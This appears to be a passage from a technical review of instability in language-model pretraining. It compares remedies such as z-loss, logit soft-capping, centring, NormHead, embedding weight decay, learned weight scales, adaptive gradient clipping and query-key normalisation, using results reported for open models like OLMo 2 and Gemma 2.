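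Yang and colleagues had a practical reason for this penalty besides stability. Programs that generate text often discourage repetition by dividing the logits of tokens already used by a number such as 1.1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities during training, but it changes the effect of this division, and so can change what the finished model writes. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 10 and 9, and the first has already been used. Dividing its logit by 1.1 lowers its share of their joint probability from 73% to 52%. With logits of 100 and 99, its share falls from 73% to 0.03%.

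### Capping and centring

Gemma 2, a model from Google, passes each logit through a soft cap:

$$l_i \leftarrow c\,\tanh(l_i/c), \qquad c = 30$$

The cap keeps every logit between -30 and 30, so a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 60 becomes 28.9. It also makes the output probabilities depend on any shift common to all the logits. If a shift raises two logits to 60 and 62, the cap shrinks the gap between them from 2 to 0.13, which makes it hard for the model to favour one strongly over the other. A large shift therefore raises the loss, and training tends to reverse it. However, if the program has already rounded the raw logits to BF16, the cap cannot restore the lost precision.

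Stollenwerk and colleagues propose to act on the average row itself. Their first method, which they call μ-centering, subtracts it from every row after each training step:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \mu$$

The average logit is then zero for every hidden state, while the probabilities and the spread of the logits stay the same. The second method, μ-loss, adds the penalty $\lambda\,\mu\cdot\mu$ to the loss, again with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. Its gradient for each row is $2\lambda\mu/V$, or about $4\times10^{-9}$ times $\mu$ for the paper's vocabulary. Surprisingly, this small gradient is enough, probably because the gradients of rare tokens are tiny too, so AdamW enlarges the penalty's gradient along with theirs.

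With tied embeddings, centring also subtracts $\mu$ from every input token's vector. This changes the network's input, so the method is no longer neutral, even in exact arithmetic.

### Does centring always lower the largest logit?

An earlier version of the paper by Stollenwerk and colleagues contained a theorem that centring lowers the largest logit. Its proof had two gaps. It replaced the maximum of a sum with the sum of the maxima, and it showed only that an upper bound on the logits falls, which doesn't mean that the logits themselves fall.

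The newer version replaces the theorem with a conditional statement. If centring shortens every row, and also lowers the largest cosine (ignoring signs) between any row and $h$, then the largest absolute logit falls. This doesn't follow either, because the proof drops the row lengths from inside the maxima, and the row with the largest cosine need not have the largest logit. A small example shows the problem. Let $h = (1, 0)$, so that each logit is simply the first entry of its row. The average row is $(0.1, 5)$:

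| Row before centring | Row after centring | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, 10) | (−5.1, 5) | −5 | −5.1 |
| (4.9, 2.5) | (4.8, −2.5) | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| (0.4, 2.5) | (0.3, −2.5) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All three rows become shorter, and the largest cosine falls from 0.891 to 0.887. Both conditions hold, but the largest absolute logit rises from 5 to 5.1. The proof works if all rows have the same length before centring, which is true of NormHead's normalised rows but not of an ordinary head.

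Centring subtracts the average logit $\bar l$ from every logit. If all logits have the same sign, as they do in an advanced drift, the largest absolute value must fall. For example, logits between −110 and −90 with an average of −100 end up between −10 and 10. When the average is close to zero, the largest absolute value can rise, but by no more than $|\bar l|$.

The measurements support this. In the runs that diverged without any remedy, centring would have lowered the largest logit at the great majority of sampled positions. So the gap in the proof doesn't undermine the method, though it does weaken the paper's claim to have found the one cause of divergence. The abstract calls the shared direction of the embeddings the source of the instability, but the conclusion calls it "an important factor". The conclusion's wording fits better with the FP32 runs of Chen and colleagues, which drifted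 without diverging.

### A comparison at high learning rates

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared the remedies by training small models at high learning rates, following Wortsman and colleagues. The best evidence that such models can stand in for large ones comes from a different instability, in which the attention scores grow too large. Wortsman and colleagues extrapolated that growth from small models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained one and found that it did. They also showed that z-loss controls the output logits in small models, but they did not predict from those models when the output logits would make a larger one diverge.

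The 2026 comparison covers five model sizes from 16 to 221 million parameters and seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without weight tying. Each of the 420 runs trained on 13.1 billion tokens in BF16, with gradient clipping at 1.0. All models normalised the queries and keys in attention to prevent the attention scores from causing separate instability. Only one of the six variants used weight decay.

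At its best learning rate, every variant reached almost the same loss. The differences appear in the learning rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the loss exceeds its best value over the seven rates:

| | 57M | 109M | 221M | 221M, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.508 | 0.344 | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.102 | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
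| Soft-capping | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| Penalty on the average row | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Centring | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.066 |

Soft-capping and the two forms of centring did about equally well, and all three did better than z-loss, but the numbers are noisy. z-loss scored 0.033 at 29 million parameters and 0.235 at 57 million, a difference that makes no sense as an effect of size. The measure averages over seven learning rates, so a single run that ends 1.4 above its normal loss adds 0.2. The gap between z-loss and centring at 221 million parameters would disappear if one z-loss run had ended 0.34 lower. Stollenwerk and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since divergence is partly due to chance.

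The gap also depends on the strength of the penalty. Of the four values of $\lambda$ tried, z-loss worked best at 0.1, a thousand times the usual value. This lowered its sensitivity to 0.047 at 57 million parameters and 0.059 at 109 million, close to the results for centring. At 221 million, the sensitivity only fell from 0.109 to 0.101, so centring still did better. At $\lambda = 100$, z-loss ruined training, with a sensitivity of 2.17 at the largest size. The penalty on the average row was much easier to set. Its sensitivity at the largest size was 0.056, 0.056 and 0.055 for $\lambda$ of 0.0001, 0.1 and 100, and it failed only at $\lambda = 10^{-7}$.

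The remedies add little training time. At 221 million parameters without tying, z-loss lengthened training by 0.8%, soft-capping by 0.7%, centring by 0.3% and the penalty on the average row by 0.2%. The run with weight decay was 0.7% faster than the baseline, which must be measurement noise, so these differences are too small to matter. At 16 million parameters, z-loss added 6.4% and soft-capping 10.0%, because the output layer accounts for a much larger share of a small model's computation. Centring should still add little time in large runs, because each GPU can centre its own columns without exchanging data if the GPUs split the embedding table along the hidden dimension.

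Weight decay may work better in practice than it did in this comparison. If AdamW moves a weight in one direction by $\eta$ at each step, and decay shrinks it by a fraction $\delta$, the weight stops growing at $\eta/\delta$. That limit is 3,000 with the comparison's $\delta$ of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.3, but only 10 with Baichuan 2's settings. Wortsman and colleagues found that weight decay reduced this kind of divergence in the larger of their models. The highest learning rate in the comparison is also 1,500 times Baichuan 2's peak rate, so a remedy that fails only at that rate may be adequate for an ordinary run.

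### A second comparison, with repeated runs

Chen and colleagues compared z-loss and centring independently, and repeated each run with five seeds. These models had no learned gains in their normalisation layers, which made them prone to fast spikes. At a peak learning rate of 0.15, the final losses and their standard errors were:

| | Loss, 162M | Loss, 404M | Spike score, 404M |
|---|---|---|---|
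| No remedy | 3.702 ± 0.014 | 3.916 ± 0.278 | 0.085 ± 0.029 |
| z-loss | 3.644 ± 0.006 | 3.214 ± 0.008 | 0.106 ± 0.040 |
| Centring | 3.646 ± 0.009 | 3.208 ± 0.004 | 0.064 ± 0.002 |
| SGD with momentum on the head | 3.644 ± 0.005 | 3.178 ± 0.002 | 0.069 ± 0.003 |

Z-loss and centring gave practically the same final loss at both sizes, and both were clearly better than no remedy. Given the size of the errors, neither clearly lowered the spike score, which is the percentage of steps at which the loss lies more than seven standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps. At 404 million parameters, the main benefit was that training no longer ended badly.

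In single runs, centring failed at learning rates of 0.21 and above at both model sizes, while z-loss failed from 0.21 in the smaller model and from 0.25 in the larger. These results don't support the ranking by Stollenwerk and colleagues, which puts centring ahead.

Chen and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row of the table. They train the output embedding with stochastic gradient descent and a momentum of 0.99, and keep AdamW for the rest of the model. Without AdamW's uneven scaling, the average row of the output embedding stays constant. Training was stable at every learning rate they tried, up to 0.3, and the method saves the memory for one of AdamW's two averages. But the output embedding then needs its own learning rate, and when its weights were stored in BF16, the model learned noticeably more slowly.

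Z-loss and centring again helped in Chen and colleagues' long runs, which used learned gains and 96 billion tokens. They then raised AdamW's $\beta_1$ for the head to 0.99, which improved the loss further. At the highest learning rate, however, the models diverged even when this setting was combined with z-loss or centring. Centring keeps the average logit at zero, so a drifting average cannot explain why the centred models diverged. The spread of their logits may have grown instead, or the trouble may have started in another layer.

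Training length may be one reason centring looked more reliable in the first comparison. The largest model there was trained on about 59 tokens per parameter, against 240 in the long runs of Chen and colleagues. Shorter runs of their 28-million-parameter models ended before the loss got worse. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps hardly changed the learning rate sensitivity, but their models used both z-loss and weight decay, which limit this kind of slow growth.

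### Where NormHead fits

With NormHead, the average logit is $\hat\mu\cdot h$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average of the rows after normalisation. The rows can still lean in a common direction, but leaning has a cost that it doesn't have in an ordinary head. Since every normalised row has length 1, the parts of the rows that differ from the average satisfy

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_i \lVert \hat e_i-\hat\mu\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert\hat\mu\rVert^2$$

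If $\hat\mu$ has length 0.9, a typical row has a component of length only 0.44 left to distinguish its token from the others. This makes confident predictions harder, so the gradient of the loss should counteract further growth in $\hat\mu$. In an ordinary head, the rows can grow longer to accommodate a shared component of any size.

NormHead therefore makes a runaway average logit unlikely but doesn't keep the average near zero. With a hidden state of length 64 pointing along $\hat\mu$, the average logit in this example would be 57.6. At that size, rounding can hide small differences between logits, but it doesn't make two quite different probabilities equal, as it can when the logits are shifted by 1,000.

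NormHead also stops the gradients of the stored rows from adding up to zero, because it projects each row's gradient in a different direction and divides it by a different length. Plain gradient descent keeps the average row fixed only when that sum is zero, so training the head with stochastic gradient descent, as Chen and colleagues suggest, would not keep the average fixed in a model with NormHead.

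Centring, by contrast, fixes the average of the rows but not their lengths, so it wouldn't stop the rows of rare tokens from shrinking, which was the problem Baichuan originally reported. It could even shorten a rare token's row if that row consists mostly of the part that all rows share.

| Remedy | What it limits | What it leaves free | Extra work in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-loss | $\log Z$ | Very negative single logits | None |
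| Max-z loss | The largest logit | All logits below it | None |
| Soft-capping | Every logit | The lengths and average of the rows | One function per logit |
| Centring | The average logit | The spread of the logits, the row lengths | None |
| NormHead | The row lengths, and each logit to the length of $h$ | A direction shared by all rows | None once the rows are stored at length 1 |

The timing of the failures also suggests that NormHead and the other remedies address different problems. Baichuan's test model was unstable from the start, whereas the logits in the small models diverged towards the end of training, so a remedy for slow drift would not necessarily have helped Baichuan's model early on. NormHead and max-z loss may each compensate for a weakness in the other, but Yang and colleagues did not publish a test of the two together.

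### What open models use

Li and colleagues considered three published fixes for their Index-1.9B model: NormHead, GLM-130B's gradient shrink, and a fixed scaling of the logits from µP, a set of rules for keeping the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. They chose NormHead as the most principled because it adjusts the scale of the head during training. Their candidates did not include z-loss or centring.

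z-loss is more common in recent open models. OLMo 2 uses it at the standard strength of 0.0001, and Stollenwerk and colleagues also list its successor, Olmo 3, among the models that use it. Marin, an open community project, included it in the recipe for a run announced in August 2026, with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. According to Chen and colleagues, Marin's tests on much smaller models showed substantially worse results when the developers left z-loss out.

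Marin's recipe also keeps the norms of its weights constant during training, so its test is the closest available evidence on whether fixed norms are enough without a limit on the logits. The result suggests that they are not. But fixing the norm of a whole weight matrix still allows individual rows to grow or shrink, so the result may not apply to NormHead, which fixes the norm of each row.

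## Can other training choices replace the embedding fixes?

OLMo 2, a family of open language models from Ai2, trained smoothly without an embedding norm, scaled embeddings or gradient shrinking, so a team can manage without these fixes. Its developers stopped weight decay from shrinking the embeddings and changed the initialisation, normalisation and optimizer settings. Other teams rescale the weight matrices or catch abnormal gradients before they reach the optimizer. It is less clear whether any one of these measures can replace an embedding fix, because most studies compare them only with an ordinary baseline, and the one study that gives figures for a direct comparison used a model of 60 million parameters.

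### Keeping the embeddings from shrinking

If small embeddings cause instability, one remedy is to keep them from becoming small. Ai2 looked for the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 2024 by passing 500 documents through checkpoints from different stages of training. Typical activations shrank during training, most in the early layers, while a few entries grew. Ten entries in the embedding layer ended up clearly above their initial range, compared with at most one in any layer after the twelfth. Ai2 suspected that both trends contributed to instability but did not test this.

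Weight decay is a likely cause of the shrinking. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model*, use a simple model of a single weight $w$ under AdamW. If the updates are mostly noise, the average square of the weight follows

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}^2] = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}[w_t^2] + c^2\eta^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay, and $c$ about 1 for a weight that receives a gradient at every step. Without decay, the last term accumulates and the weight keeps growing. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance when the weight has a typical size of

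$$\sigma = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, so the square root is √(0.0004 / (2 × 0.1)) ≈ 0.045. This is more than twice the initial size of 0.02, so weight decay does not necessarily make the embeddings of common tokens small.

Rare tokens fare worse because their $c$ is lower. In a simulation by Nakatsuka and Kubo, a weight that received a gradient in 1% of steps settled at about half the size of one that received a gradient at every step. They also trained small language models with weight decay on the embeddings. The rows of frequent tokens settled at 0.96 to 0.99 times $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, those of less frequent tokens at 0.69 and those of rare tokens at 0.36. Takase and colleagues' argument implies that a normalisation layer would then magnify the gradient of a rare token's embedding about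 2.7 times as much as that of a common one. Rows of tokens that never occurred shrank to zero. At a learning rate of 0.0003, such a row keeps 5% of its length after 100,000 steps.

A lower learning rate and a higher AdamW $\epsilon$ can make the embeddings even smaller. The size at which embeddings settle is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so it drops by a factor of about three when the schedule lowers the rate to a tenth. The older OLMo models also used an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, at which a gradient entry of $2.5\times10^{-7}$ produces a step of only 2.4% of full size, too small to keep an embedding row from shrinking. OLMo 2's lower $\epsilon$ may have removed part of the problem by itself.

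*2 OLMo 2 Furious* also reports a direct test of weight decay, in which the embeddings shrank steadily with decay while the gradient norm rose. Without decay, about 9 steps in 10,000 were outliers instead of 16, which is the modest drop in the spike score already described. The developers had first tried the remedies of Takase and colleagues but found that these affected the speed of convergence. They give no figures for that comparison, so it shows which option they preferred but not which one prevents more spikes.

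The effect of weight decay on the embeddings on model quality is uncertain. *OLMoE* (2024) found that a related mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with this decay, and kept it. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's small models, removing the decay lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.06.

### OLMo 2 also changed where it normalises

OLMo 2 normalises the output of each sub-layer instead of its input:

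$$x' = x + g \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$$

where RMSNorm stands for the normalisation alone and $g$ is its learned gain, written separately. This arrangement changes how much small embeddings matter, as the formula shows, although the developers do not make this argument. The gain starts at 1, so the first attention sub-layer adds a vector with entries of about that size to an embedding with entries of about 0.02. Every later sub-layer therefore starts out with a large shortcut, which is what an embedding norm is meant to provide. Small embeddings can still magnify the gradient that passes back through the first attention sub-layer, but only the embedding table lies below it.

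This protection changes during training because OLMo 2 applies weight decay to the gains. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gain of the first attention sub-layer fell to 0.15 after 40,000 steps and 0.055 after 150,000. Over the same period, the embeddings grew from 0.02 to 0.068 and then 0.12. By then, the embedding was large compared with what the sub-layer added and had become the main part of the shortcut.

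The magnification in the first attention sub-layer depends on the gain divided by the size of the embedding. OLMo 2's attention normalises its queries and keys, so doubling $x$ doubles the attention output, and RMSNorm then removes the doubling. The derivative of the sub-layer's contribution is therefore proportional to $g/\sigma$. Nakatsuka and Kubo trained small models with each combination of decay settings, using three random seeds for each. The table gives their averages after 22,000 steps, with sizes in units of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, and adds this ratio:

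| Weight decay applied to | Embeddings of common tokens | Gain of first attention sub-layer | Gain ÷ embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.00 | 14.5 | 4.8 | 4.354 |
| Gains only (as in OLMo 2) | 2.57 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 4.302 |
| Embeddings only | 0.96 | 14.1 | 15 | 4.393 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.359 |

OLMo 2's choice gave both the lowest ratio and the lowest loss. But the experiment did not count spikes, and the models trained on only 90 million tokens, so it doesn't show that the lower ratio improves stability.

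Embeddings that keep growing make it harder to give the model a new vocabulary later. A fixed learning rate changes larger embeddings more slowly in relative terms, and the rest of the model has adapted to the old ones. Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the embeddings of OLMo 2 checkpoints with random ones and retrained them for 300 steps. The loss was 0.22 higher for the 300,000-step checkpoint than for the 40,000-step one. The later checkpoint no longer did worse when they scaled the learning rate with the magnitude of the old embeddings and started from the old rows in shuffled order.

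OLMo 2's stability seems to be repeatable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes another 1-billion-parameter model trained in much the same way and reports no significant spikes in its loss or gradient norm. That run used all of OLMo 2's changes, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

### Initial weights and learned scales

OLMo 2's change to weight initialisation had a larger measured effect than removing weight decay from the embeddings. Earlier OLMo models gave later layers smaller initial weights. At a width of 4,096, the output matrices started with a standard deviation of 0.011 in the first layer and 0.002 in the thirty-second. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 everywhere. The developers compared the two schemes with a shortened warm-up, which made spikes appear quickly. The new scheme had no loss spikes and reduced the spike score of the gradient norm from 0.40 to 0.03, although the model converged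 slightly more slowly. The developers did not compare the new scheme with an embedding fix.

This result supports the view of Nishida and colleagues that very small weights are easily disturbed. Their method, WeSaR, multiplies each stored matrix $W$ by a learned number $\alpha$:

$$\bar W = \alpha W$$

The model computes with $\bar W$, while the optimizer updates $W$ and $\alpha$. All stored matrices start with a standard deviation of 0.0063, and $\alpha$ starts at the value that gives $\bar W$ its intended initial size.

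Their 13-billion-parameter model shows why this could help. With the usual initialisation, the last matrix of each sub-layer starts with a standard deviation of about 0.001, which is also the peak learning rate, so a full AdamW step at that rate would be as large as a typical weight. With WeSaR, the same step is about 16% of a typical stored weight in every matrix. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of $W$ by $\alpha$, but AdamW cancels that factor, just as it cancels a constant embedding gradient shrink.

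Perplexity improved at all three sizes:

| | WikiText, usual | WikiText, WeSaR | LAMBADA, usual | LAMBADA, WeSaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 26.57 | 25.07 | 33.56 | 31.89 |
| 1.3B | 16.55 | 14.51 | 26.29 | 22.87 |
| 13B | 12.72 | 12.05 | 21.79 | 21.57 |

Each model trained on 30 billion tokens, which for the largest is only about a tenth of a normal run. The evidence is strongest at 1.3 billion parameters, where Nishida and colleagues repeated shorter runs five times. WeSaR lowered the average WikiText perplexity in these runs from 20.64 to 17.74, and its standard deviation from 0.52 to 0.05. It made training 2% longer but added nothing to the finished model, because developers can multiply $\alpha$ into each matrix after training.

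But WeSaR does not replace an embedding fix, because it scales the embeddings too. Its learned scale for the embedding table starts at about 158, which raises the embeddings' standard deviation from 0.0063 to 1. The models it was compared with also had scaled embeddings, so the experiments measure what learned scales add to scaled embeddings and don't test training without embedding scaling.

YuLan-Mini, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China, combines similar learned scales with the µP scaling rules. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *YuLan-Mini*, wanted to train a deep model with 56 layers at a learning rate of 0.01, far above the usual range. They tested the ingredients on a model of 0.2 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on LAMBADA:

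| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.86% |
| Weight decay | 23.06% |
| Weight decay and µP | 27.57% |
| The same, with smaller sub-layer outputs in deep models | 28.93% |
| The same, with learned scales | 29.37% |

µP improved accuracy, but the loss spiked and the run eventually diverged. Shrinking the sub-layer outputs made training more stable. The learned scales then added 0.44 points and 5% to the training time, a gain that could be chance if each score comes from a single run. µP itself includes a factor for the embeddings, so this experiment doesn't test a recipe without an embedding fix either.

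Hu and colleagues advise against using an embedding norm, or separate weight decay for the embeddings, to keep embeddings large. They say that either can prevent necessary updates to the gain of an RMSNorm, whose output then collapses to very small values, and that the attention weights and the loss then spike. Their main text shows a run with such a collapse but no comparison that traces it to an embedding norm. Weight decay on the gains could have a similar effect. In one small model that Nakatsuka and Kubo trained with OLMo 2's official decay settings, 49% of the query and key gains fell below 0.05. Hu and colleagues' warning is a reason to monitor the gains, but it is weak evidence against an embedding norm.

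### Handling gradient spikes before they reach the weights

A team can also leave the network unchanged and limit the damage from abnormal gradients. ZClip, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adjusts the clipping limit to the recent behaviour of the gradient norm. It keeps a moving average $\mu$ of the norm and a moving standard deviation $\sigma$, with a memory of roughly 33 steps, and computes how unusual the new norm is:

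$$z = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_2-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If $z$ exceeds 2.5, ZClip shrinks the gradient to a norm of $\mu + (2.5^2/z)\,\sigma$, so the most extreme gradients end up closest to the mean norm. For example, if the norm has a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a gradient of norm 0.9 has a $z$ of 14, and ZClip shrinks its norm to 0.22.

The main comparison used a 1-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. AutoClip, an older adaptive method, sets its limit at a chosen percentile of all past gradient norms:

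| Clipping | Loss spikes | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2.90 |
| Fixed limit of 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 |

At a learning rate of 0.003, training failed with the fixed clipping limit but succeeded with ZClip. The ZClip run needed 18.6 billion fewer tokens to reach the best loss of the fixed-limit runs. At 0.005 both failed, because the gradient norm stayed high and no longer stood out from its recent average. All these runs used $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so some of the spikes might not have occurred at the more common 0.95. Kumar and colleagues compared ZClip only with other kinds of clipping, not with an embedding fix.

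Unlike the embedding gradient shrink, ZClip scales the gradients of all layers together and acts only on unusual steps, so AdamW does not cancel it. In the earlier example, the embedding table and the rest of the model usually have equal gradient norms, and the table's grows a hundredfold for one step. ZClip would leave the table with 1.4 times its usual gradient. A fixed limit of 1.0 would leave it with 3.3 times, or 33 times if the shrink were also used.

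*SPAM* treats every weight separately. It compares the square of each new gradient entry with that weight's moving average of squares $v$, and limits the entry when the ratio exceeds a threshold $\theta$ of 5,000:

$$g \leftarrow \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\sqrt{\theta v} \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{g^2}{v} > \theta$$

Every 500 steps it also resets both of Adam's averages to zero and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

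SPAM mainly helps weights to resume learning after a gradient spike. Its threshold is so high that the limit hardly reduces the immediate update. If a gradient entry is suddenly 1,000 times its usual size and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the weight moves by a total of about 32 times the learning rate without the limit and 29 times with it. Without the limit, the abnormal entry also inflates $v$ about a thousandfold, so once momentum has faded, the weight's next updates are only about 3% of their normal size. With the limit they are about 41%, and the next reset removes what is left of the inflated average.

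*SPAM* is also the only one of these studies that gives figures for the embedding fixes. Its authors trained a 60-million-parameter model on 1.1 billion tokens, trying several learning rates for each method:

| Change to Adam | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Embedding gradient shrink | 34.48 |
| None | 34.09 |
| Scaled embeddings | 33.87 |
| Embedding norm | 33.61 |
| Ordinary clipping at 1.0 | 33.33 |
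| SPAM | 30.46 |

Scaled embeddings and the embedding norm clearly reduced the number of gradient spikes, while gradient shrinking made little or no difference, as Takase and colleagues had also found. None of the three did as well as ordinary clipping, which the embedding-fix runs did not use. At 1 billion parameters SPAM still beat ordinary clipping, with a perplexity of 14.66 against 15.22, but that comparison did not include the embedding fixes. *SPAM* reports small bumps in the loss but no severe spikes, so the results show that the method can improve a run that is already going reasonably well, but not that it can save one that would otherwise fail.

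### Normalising or clipping queries and keys

No embedding fix prevents one kind of attention instability. If the matrices that produce queries and keys grow, the attention scores grow too, until the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position or the numbers overflow. A Pre-LN model normalises the input before computing queries and keys, which removes the effect of the embedding's size.

Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys. Each attention layer splits the queries and keys into parts and computes scores from each part separately. If RMSNorm treats every part separately, with 128 entries per part and gains of 1, no score can exceed $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. OLMo 2 normalises all the parts together, so one part can have a larger magnitude than the others. In its 7-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 entries in 32 parts, this raises the limit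 to about 362, though typical scores are far lower. The previous OLMo generation clipped every entry of the queries and keys to between −8 and 8, which allows scores up to 724.

OLMo 2's developers tested QK-norm together with moving normalisation from the inputs of layers to their outputs. The two changes lowered the spike score of the gradient norm from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither worked well alone. One likely reason is that normalising outputs leaves the input of attention unnormalised. Without QK-norm, doubling that input would quadruple the attention scores, so the size of the embeddings could affect attention.

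QK-norm slows training by an amount that depends on the model. *OLMoE* reports that it prevented a large spike in the gradient norm and slightly improved the training loss, but reduced throughput by almost 10%. In Hu and colleagues' small, deep test model, it stopped the gradients from diverging but lengthened training by 24%, with almost no gain in accuracy. The teams compared QK-norm with models that lacked it, not with an embedding fix.

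### What current open models disclose

Among recent open models, methods that control attention and the output logits are easier to find than fixes at the input embedding. OLMo 2 combines QK-norm, normalisation of sub-layer outputs, gradient clipping at 1.0 and z-loss. (The text of its report gives the z-loss strength as $10^{-4}$, but the report's architecture summary and the official configuration give $10^{-5}$.) Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise sub-layer outputs, according to Nakatsuka and Kubo. Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models also use QK-norm.

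Scaled embeddings have held up best among the input-side fixes. YuLan-Mini and MiniCPM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues list for comparison, both use them. Both models also tie their input and output embeddings and train at a peak learning rate of 0.01, where an input-side fix is most likely to matter. Meituan's LongCat team still benefited from scaling or normalising the embeddings in 2026, but the benefit was lower loss, not better stability.

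Large runs disclosed in 2026 also relied on other protection, such as the z-loss in Marin's recipe and the many rollbacks during K2-Horizon's pre-training.
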